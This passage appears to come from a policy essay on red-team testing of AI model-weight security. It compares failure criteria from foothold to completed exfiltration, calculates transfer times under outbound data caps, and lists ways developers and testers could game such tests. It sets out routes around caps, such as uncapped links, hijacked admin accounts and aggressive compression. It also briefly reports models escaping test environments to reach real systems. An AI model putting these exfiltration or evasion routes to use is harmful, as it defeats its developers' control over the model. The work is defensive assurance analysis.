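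Suppose the laboratory recovers 100 bits of a 128-bit key. The other 28 bits have about 268 million possible values, and a computer that tests a billion a second could try them all in under a second, so the evaluator can treat the key as compromised. If the laboratory recovers only 40 bits, the same computer would need nearly ten billion years to try every value of the remaining 88. Without a better way to get those bits, the attack has failed, even though it has exposed almost a third of the key.

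This method puts the line where the rest of the attack becomes routine, and the evaluator has to explain why it is routine. At the invented developer, an assessor could apply the rule to a team that has moved the encrypted weight file outside the company and shown that it can request the key. The assessor couldn't apply the arithmetic to a team that has read a tenth of the weights, because nobody can guess the other nine tenths by trying every possibility.

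### Reaching nuclear material and removing it

The US Department of Energy distinguishes between protecting plutonium and highly enriched uranium by denying intruders access to the material and by containing intruders so that they can't take it away. It tests its sites with mock attacks by armed teams, and the choice of strategy affects what counts as a loss for the site.

Under a containment strategy, guards can still succeed after intruders reach the material, by stopping them on the way out. This makes sense if the danger is what a group could do with stolen material later, at another site. The intruders have to get out of the building, past the fence and along the road outside, which gives the guards more time.

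With some materials, intruders might be able to build a crude nuclear device on the spot or cause a dangerous release. They would not need to leave, so guards who surrounded the building would be too late. For those materials the strategy is denial, and the defense has failed once the intruders reach the material with enough time to use it.

Two mock attacks can therefore end with the same people in the same room, and one can count as a failure and the other not. The verdict depends on what an intruder can do there, which the site's managers have to work out for each material before the exercise. For model weights, the corresponding positions are F4, where the team can read the weights, and F6, where a readable copy is outside.

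### The lines side by side

| Asset and rule | Type of rule | Stage that counts as failure | Reason for the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Reportable incident | Death or injury that results from access, modification or exfiltration | Officials hear only about events that have hurt someone |
| Model weights, FRONTIER Act (bill) | Reportable incident | Unauthorised access | Officials hear about a compromise before harm follows |
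| Model weights, AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Reportable incident | An attempted theft with a credible prospect of success | Early warning |
| Model weights, EU Code | Reportable incident | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration | The breach is serious even if no harm has followed yet |
| Cash and valuables, UL 687 | Failed test | An open door or a hole of six square inches within the rated time | A burglar can take valuables out through it |
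| Contents of a safe, EN 1143-1 | Failed test | Partial or complete access for fewer units than the grade requires | Small and large openings expose different contents |
| Contents of a strongroom, EN 1143-1 | Failed test | Complete access for fewer units than the grade requires | Most contents are probably out of reach through a small hole |
| Classified documents, Class 5 vault door | Failed test | Entry within a time that depends on the traces left | A spy can copy documents without the owner noticing |
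| Smartcard key, Common Criteria | Failed test | Access to part of the key, if finishing is realistic and the total effort is below the threshold | The rest of the attack is routine |
| Nuclear material that intruders could use on the spot | Failed test | Reaching the material with time to use it | The harm doesn't require removal |
| Other guarded nuclear material | Failed test | Removing the material | The harm comes later, somewhere else |

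## Choosing the stage at which weight protection has failed

At the end of the invented developer's twelve-week test, the red team could read the weights but not remove them. No law or standard determines whether that counts as failure, so before the test the developer and its testers have to commit to the flag that will. The four serious candidates are a foothold on any workstation (F1), decrypted weights readable (F4), a surrogate file staged for transfer (F5), and the surrogate received outside (F6).

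If the failure criterion is early in the attack chain, some developers will fail even though their weights were never in danger. A late criterion will pass some developers even though a more patient thief would have taken their weights. F4 is the best choice for most developers, because a thief who gets that far usually needs only a connection and a few hours to take the weights. The exception is a developer whose cap on outbound data is so low that copying out a usable set of weights would take longer than any intruder is likely to stay.

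### Any foothold (F1)

The case for F1 starts with the limited time in a test. A red team that controls only one workstation when a twelve-week test ends has to stop, but a real attacker can continue, and the SolarWinds attackers had 14 months.

The stages after the foothold are also getting cheaper. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened but undefended network, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects models that anyone can download to have similar abilities during 2027. If he is right, attackers with little skill may soon get much further into a network from a compromised workstation.

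A foothold can also expose algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make a developer's models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines how developers could protect them. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. The insights are compact and scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A thief can learn one from a conversation or a visible screen, so limits on outbound data give little protection. An ordinary researcher's workstation may well contain several.

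Losing research insights is serious, but it is a different loss from losing weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a separate scale of five security levels for insights, and they accept that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. If that developer failed a weight-protection test because someone had read its research notes, it would be failing on a claim it never made. A developer that wants to test both should add a separate flag, such as "a named research document readable", with its own criterion.

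The main objection to F1 is that nobody can keep every attacker out, which is also why SpecterOps starts its tests inside. An F1 rule gives no credit for defenses behind the first layer. A developer with a well-guarded key service and a strict outbound cap would get the same verdict as one that keeps its weights on an open file server. The rule would therefore give developers good reason to spend money on email filters rather than on those later defenses.

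A test that nearly everyone fails also provides very little information. CISA's teams got a foothold from outside at all five organisations in its published accounts, though they held it for only a few minutes at the water utility. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and testers can get a foothold at 99 percent of careless developers and 95 percent of careful ones. A developer's failure at F1 then raises the chance that it is careless from 50 percent to 51 percent. If testers reach F4 at 60 percent of careless developers and 10 percent of careful ones, a failure at F4 raises that chance from 50 percent to 86 percent.

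A foothold on the workstation of an engineer who can read the weights directly is much more serious than a foothold at reception. Supporters of F1 could narrow it to such workstations, but there the team reaches F1 and F4 together, so the F4 rule already covers the case. Any other foothold is better treated as a finding that the developer has to fix.

### Decrypted weights readable (F4)

Before F4, an attacker has a workstation, a login or an encrypted file, none of which is enough to run the model. At F4, the attacker can read the model itself. All three routes to the invented developer's weights pass through this stage, and only the transfer remains after it. The transfer is the hardest step for a red team to demonstrate, because the team's contract may forbid moving real weights or the team may run out of time. If the criterion requires the transfer anyway, a developer can pass because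 of a defence that nobody tested. If that defence later fails against a real thief, the developer can't recall the copy.

An intruder may not need a copy of the weights to do harm. Nevo points out in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that even confidential computing doesn't prevent someone from abusing a model on the developer's own servers. Two incidents in 2026 show how long such misuse can last. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that members of a private online forum got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and had used it regularly since. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) describes how attackers stole a key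 to a developer's public models from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and ran up about $600,000 of usage in three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its normal usage is high.

Neither report mentions stolen weights, so the incidents support F4 less than they first seem to. Both groups used a model through an interface, much as a customer does, and didn't need access to its weights. An F4 rule would not have flagged either incident. A developer worried about misuse that doesn't involve stolen weights needs another flag, such as "model usable without the developer's monitoring". The developer can also end this kind of misuse by cutting off access, which it can't do with a stolen copy.

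The best objection to F4 is that it doesn't count the last layer of defence, which is limiting how much data can leave. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. It expects these limits to become low enough that a thief would find it very hard to finish copying the weights before being detected, even after having "otherwise significantly compromised our systems". Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes an extreme version, in which the total upload allowance is so small that an attacker with complete control of the servers still couldn't get the model out. If a developer built a working defence of this kind, F4 would still count its weight protection as failed, and other developers would see little reason to build the same defence.

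But such a developer deserves credit only if its cap would have held, and for most connections a short calculation shows that it would not.

### How long the last step takes

The transfer time is the file size divided by the rate at which data can leave. The invented developer's file is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, it takes 8,000 seconds to send. The last column of the table uses the effective size of 100 gigabytes.

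| Outbound rate | Whole file, 1 terabyte | Effective size, 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 50 gigabytes per year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 100 bits per second | About 2,500 years | About 250 years |

The first three rates are ordinary for an office or a small data centre. A team that reaches F4 and has the 100-megabit connection to itself can copy out the whole file within a day. At such rates, an assessor can treat reaching F4 as a completed theft.

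The fourth row is the cap set by the invented developer, which works out at about 13,000 bits per second. The last row is a limit Nevo suggests for employees who want to run their own code on the weights. He reasons that a person can't take in more than about 100 bits per second anyway.

F4 is recoverable if the maximum amount of data that could have left is far less than a thief could use. In the two weeks after the red team reached F4, at most 1.9 gigabytes could have passed through the developer's capped link. A developer that finds a real intruder at that point can remove them, replace the key and repair the server, and the intruder will have under 2 percent of the data they need. The blue team still has to find and remove the intruder before the time in the last column runs out.

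Even with a cap, F4 can be unrecoverable if there is a second way out, such as an uncapped connection from the storage that holds the encrypted file. A cap also does not stop a person from carrying a storage device out of the building. If the cap is a software setting that an administrator can change, a thief who takes over the administrator's account can change it too.

The file a thief needs may also be smaller than the developer assumes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could compress it far more than normal use allows, which shortens the transfer. The developer should therefore repeat the calculation for the smallest size that its own researchers consider usable.

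The hardest limit to get around is commercial, because a cap can't be lower than the output customers need. At roughly six bytes per word, a cap of 50 gigabytes a year allows 23 million words a day, which might be enough for an internal research tool but not for a popular chatbot. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about research by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a leading model. If ten data centres share that output equally, each needs an allowance of 100 gigabytes a day. A thief who could use all of one centre's allowance could take data equal to the effective size in one day and the whole file in ten.

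Researchers have suggested ways to tighten the limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes compressing outputs, which allows a lower limit because text compresses much better than weights do. It also suggests that the most capable models only answer short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text for the customer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes requiring every message that leaves a server to match an incoming request. These ideas are promising, but an assessor should give credit only for controls that the developer already runs and that a red team has tried to defeat.

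### Surrogate ready to leave (F5)

F5 is stronger evidence than F4, because a team that can read a server's memory may still be unable to assemble a complete copy without crashing the server or running out of space. The exercise can also stop at F5, just before the step that the contract may forbid, so no large file crosses other companies' networks or ends up on a tester's laptop. Safe testing uses a similar rule, under which a safe fails once the hole is large enough.

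However, a team can skip F5 by sending the surrogate out piece by piece, so a rule that mentions only F5 would pass a developer even after the team had stolen the whole surrogate. The short message that helps to prove F5 is also weak evidence, because it shows that a route exists but not how much data the route can carry. At the invented developer, a 1-kilobyte message gets through the capped link in under a second, but the surrogate would take two years.

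To fix both faults, the rule can say "F5 or F6" and the team can send a larger sample over a fixed period. If the team gets 2 gigabytes out in a day and nobody stops it, the full 100 gigabytes would take 50 days at that rate. If it gets out only 137 megabytes, the invented developer's daily allowance, the cap is working. The 50-day estimate assumes that the remaining days would go like the first, so the assessor has to label it as an extrapolation.

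With those changes, F5 is a reasonable criterion for a developer that has serious controls to stop someone who can read the weights from sending them out. Many developers have no such controls, so anyone who can read their weights can also copy them to a disk. For those developers, F5 marks the same failure as F4 but takes a few more days to reach, and the red team would do better to spend those days on something else.

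### Surrogate received outside (F6)

The developer promised to prevent theft, and F6 is the only flag that shows a theft has happened. If weight protection counts as failed only at F6, the developer gets credit for whichever layer stops the attack, including the last. This suits layered defence, whose designers expect the outer layers to fail sometimes. Brown and colleagues use a similar rule in their model of weight theft. They count an attack as failed if the defenders detect it before the attackers have taken the whole model, and they treat a partial copy as far less valuable than a complete one. F6 also requires the least judgment, since an observer can watch the file arrive.

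The hypothetical developer can't fail a twelve-week test unless the team gets around the cap, even if every other protection has failed. An almost certain pass is as uninformative as a failure at F1. A less scrupulous developer could deliberately keep the test short to get such a pass.

F6 also lets a developer depend on a single defence. A developer that claims SL4 still passes if the red team gets through three of its four layers, although it would fail under RAND's rule for independent layers.

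Defenders of F6 can answer that the line is in the right place and the test is at fault. The developer could give a team access to F4 on the first day so that it can spend all twelve weeks on the transfer. This would test the last stage much better, and any developer that relies on an outbound cap should commission such a test. But it still wouldn't last two years. If the team hasn't beaten the cap by the end, someone has to calculate what a thief with more time could have taken, which is the same calculation that decides whether F4 is recoverable.

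So F6 should always be enough to fail a developer, and F4 should be too unless the developer can show that a usable copy would have stayed inside.

### Three runs under four rules

Suppose the invented developer commissions three more runs, each lasting twelve weeks.

Run A starts from a workstation that the control team supplies. The red team reaches F2 in week four and F4 in week seven, and the blue team never notices. The red team then spends five weeks trying to send the surrogate out in pieces, but the controls on the capped link block every attempt.

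Run B starts from outside with no help. The red team takes over a workstation in week three and gets into the research cluster in week seven. The blue team detects and evicts it three days later, and the red team fails to get back in.

Run C also starts from a supplied workstation. The red team reaches F2 but can't access the encrypted weights, so the control team gives it an account that can read them (F3). The red team then obtains the key on its own, reaches F4, and stages the surrogate on a storage server (F5). That server has an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second that the cap doesn't cover. The control team stops the run there because the contract forbids bulk transfers from any machine that also holds the real weights.

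| Failure criterion | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: any foothold | No verdict, F1 granted | Fail | No verdict, F1 granted |
| F4: decrypted weights readable | Fail | Pass | Fail, given F3 |
| F5: surrogate ready to leave | Pass | Pass | Fail, given F3 |
| F6: surrogate received outside | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Under F1, the developer fails only run B, in which the red team made the least progress and the blue team did its job. The developer can't fail the other two runs, because a granted stage counts as untested. If the assessor counted granted footholds as reached, the developer would fail both before the teams started work.

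Under F6, the developer passes all three runs. It passes run C because of a contract clause, even though the surrogate was a little over two hours from being outside.

F4 and F5 give different verdicts only for run A. In that run, every protection before the outbound controls had failed, so the verdict depends on how much the assessor trusts those controls.

The developer may object that the team in run C had help. Nevo answers that if a team succeeds with privileges, the developer "can't go back and say" that an attacker without them would have failed. One privilege he suggests is a set of three cards, each of which lets the team past one system that it can't break. His answer holds if the parties agreed beforehand which attacker the help stood for. Even then, the access rules that stopped the team in run C have not failed. The protection of the key and of the storage server's connection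 failed against someone who can read the encrypted file. If the developer claims that its layers are independent, this is enough to count as a failure of weight protection.

### Three grades of verdict

A single dividing line wrongly groups run A with either run B or run C, but three grades can separate them. To use the grades, the developer first has to state its claim period, which is how long an attack it claims to withstand and may be much longer than the test. Suppose the invented developer sets it at 14 months, the time the SolarWinds attackers had. The developer also has to state how much of the model would be usable to an attacker, which here is 100 gigabytes.

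| Verdict | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | A usable amount arrives outside, or the team can read the decrypted weights and a usable amount could leave within the claim period | The developer withdraws its claim until a new test |
| Conditional pass with required repairs | The team can read the decrypted weights, but tested controls would keep a usable amount inside for the whole claim period; or it reaches F2 or F3 and the blue team doesn't notice | The developer makes the listed repairs by a fixed date, and a team retests those stages |
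| Pass | The defences stop the team before F4, or the blue team removes it, after the team has had the agreed time to try | The developer deals with other findings in the normal way |

Run A narrowly earns a conditional pass. At 50 gigabytes a year, a thief who found a way to use the capped link could take 58 gigabytes in 14 months, which is less than the 100 needed for a usable copy. If later research showed that 50 gigabytes was enough for a working model, the same run would be a fail. The repairs should therefore include lowering the cap as well as closing the route to the servers and finding out why nobody noticed the team.

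Run B is a pass for an outsider who starts without help, though one run is weak evidence of how often such attackers would succeed. Run B provides no evidence about insiders or suppliers.

Run C fails because the storage server's connection could have sent 100 gigabytes out in 2.2 hours. A developer that thinks this is harsh can extend the cap to the storage servers and ask for a retest, which is probably what everyone would want.

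The original twelve-week test resembled run A, except that the team had only two weeks to attack the outbound controls. The calculated result favours the developer, but two weeks is a short test of a defence that decides the whole verdict. The assessor should withhold the verdict until another team has started from F4 and spent longer on the transfer. A run gets no grade for a stage if it ends before the team has had the agreed time at that stage.

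There are good reasons to distrust a middle grade such as a conditional pass. A regulator may want to know whether a model is safe to keep on these servers, and a conditional pass doesn't clearly answer that. The press release will also mention the pass but may leave out the condition. And if a developer can get a conditional pass every year, it has no strong reason to finish the repairs.

A deadline deals with most of this, because the verdict automatically becomes a fail if the developer misses it. Until the retest, the developer should describe its protection as unconfirmed and never quote the verdict without its condition. For run A, the wording might be "Conditional pass: the team could read the weights, and only the limit on outbound data kept them inside." A two-grade system is simpler, but the client will press the assessor to give run A a "pass".

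### What to settle before the test

The test plan should name the attacker, the claim period, the routes under test and the flag that counts as failure. It should also state how much of the model counts as usable. Otherwise, a developer that loses 60 gigabytes of weights can argue afterwards that this wasn't enough to be usable.

If the developer wants credit for an outbound cap, it should list every connection that could carry data away from anywhere the weights are stored or used. Someone outside the group that runs the cap should then measure the rate on each. Such a list would have revealed the storage server's connection before run C began.

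The plan should set a minimum time for the last stages, since a team that arrives late will have little chance to test them. It should also fix the number of cards or leg-ups, the attacker each one represents, and its effect on the verdict. If the contract forbids the final transfer, the plan has to specify what evidence, such as a one-day sample, will replace it.

One person or body outside both teams should decide the verdict and approve the list of repairs. This is easier if that judge has already agreed to a few worked examples. The parties could grade runs A, B and C together before their own test starts, while nobody knows whom each answer will favor.

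Even a careful plan can rest on a mistake about the test environment. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists what contracts normally cover, including targets, excluded systems, credentials, stop conditions and evidence. It argues that they should also let the client find out later whether a faulty set-up affected its results. It cites Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs, which found three cases of models reaching real systems from test environments. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed.

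In a weight-protection test, the equivalent mistake might be a cap switched off for maintenance, or a surrogate placed outside the cap. The tester should keep a dated record of the configuration, and the contract should let either side reopen the verdict if that record turns out to be wrong.

### How each side could exploit the rules

Developers want to pass, and testers want to be paid, look skilful and get more work, so at least one of them can exploit any rule for choosing the stage that counts as failure.

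| Rule | What a developer could do | What a tester could do |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Start every test from a granted foothold, so that nobody ever tests F1 | Persuade one employee to click on a link, declare success and do no further work |
| F4 | Spread the model over many servers so that a team with most of it fails the check | Go after an old model with weaker protection |
| F5 | Leave too little storage space for a full-size copy | Stage the surrogate somewhere the real weights could never go |
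| F6 | Keep the test short, or lower the cap until it is over | Ask for a small surrogate that is easy to send |
| Graded verdicts | Negotiate easy repairs and a distant deadline | Require repairs that the tester's own company sells |

The developer's trick under F4 works because the proof requires all 20 fingerprints to be right. If ten servers each hold a tenth of the model, a team that can read nine of them will usually fail the check. The control team could instead accept 15 or more correct fingerprints. A team with 90 percent of the weights would then pass 99 percent of the time, and a team with half of them would pass 2 percent of the time.

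To stop a developer from lowering its cap just for the exercise, the assessor can ask for a log of the setting over the previous year and use the highest rate in it. If the cap was 10 megabits per second in an ordinary month, the assessor reaches a verdict as if an intruder could have had a usable copy of the weights in 22 hours. A fixed minimum length for the test removes most of what a developer could gain from a short one, and if the developer refuses to extend the test, the assessor should report that.

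Testers are easier to control through the contract. The plan can specify the model and where the surrogate has to start, and the contract can require the team to keep working for the whole period, even after an early success. A tester that finds a weakness shouldn't also sell the repair, and a different company should do the retest.

The developer's advantage under graded verdicts is harder to remove, because somebody has to judge which repairs are sufficient. Writing the minimum repairs into the plan helps. For any run that reaches F4, the plan could require the developer to close the route the red team used, show that the blue team now notices the same behaviour, and have a new team attack the outbound controls for at least six weeks. The body that decides the verdict can add to that list after the test but shouldn't be able to shorten it.
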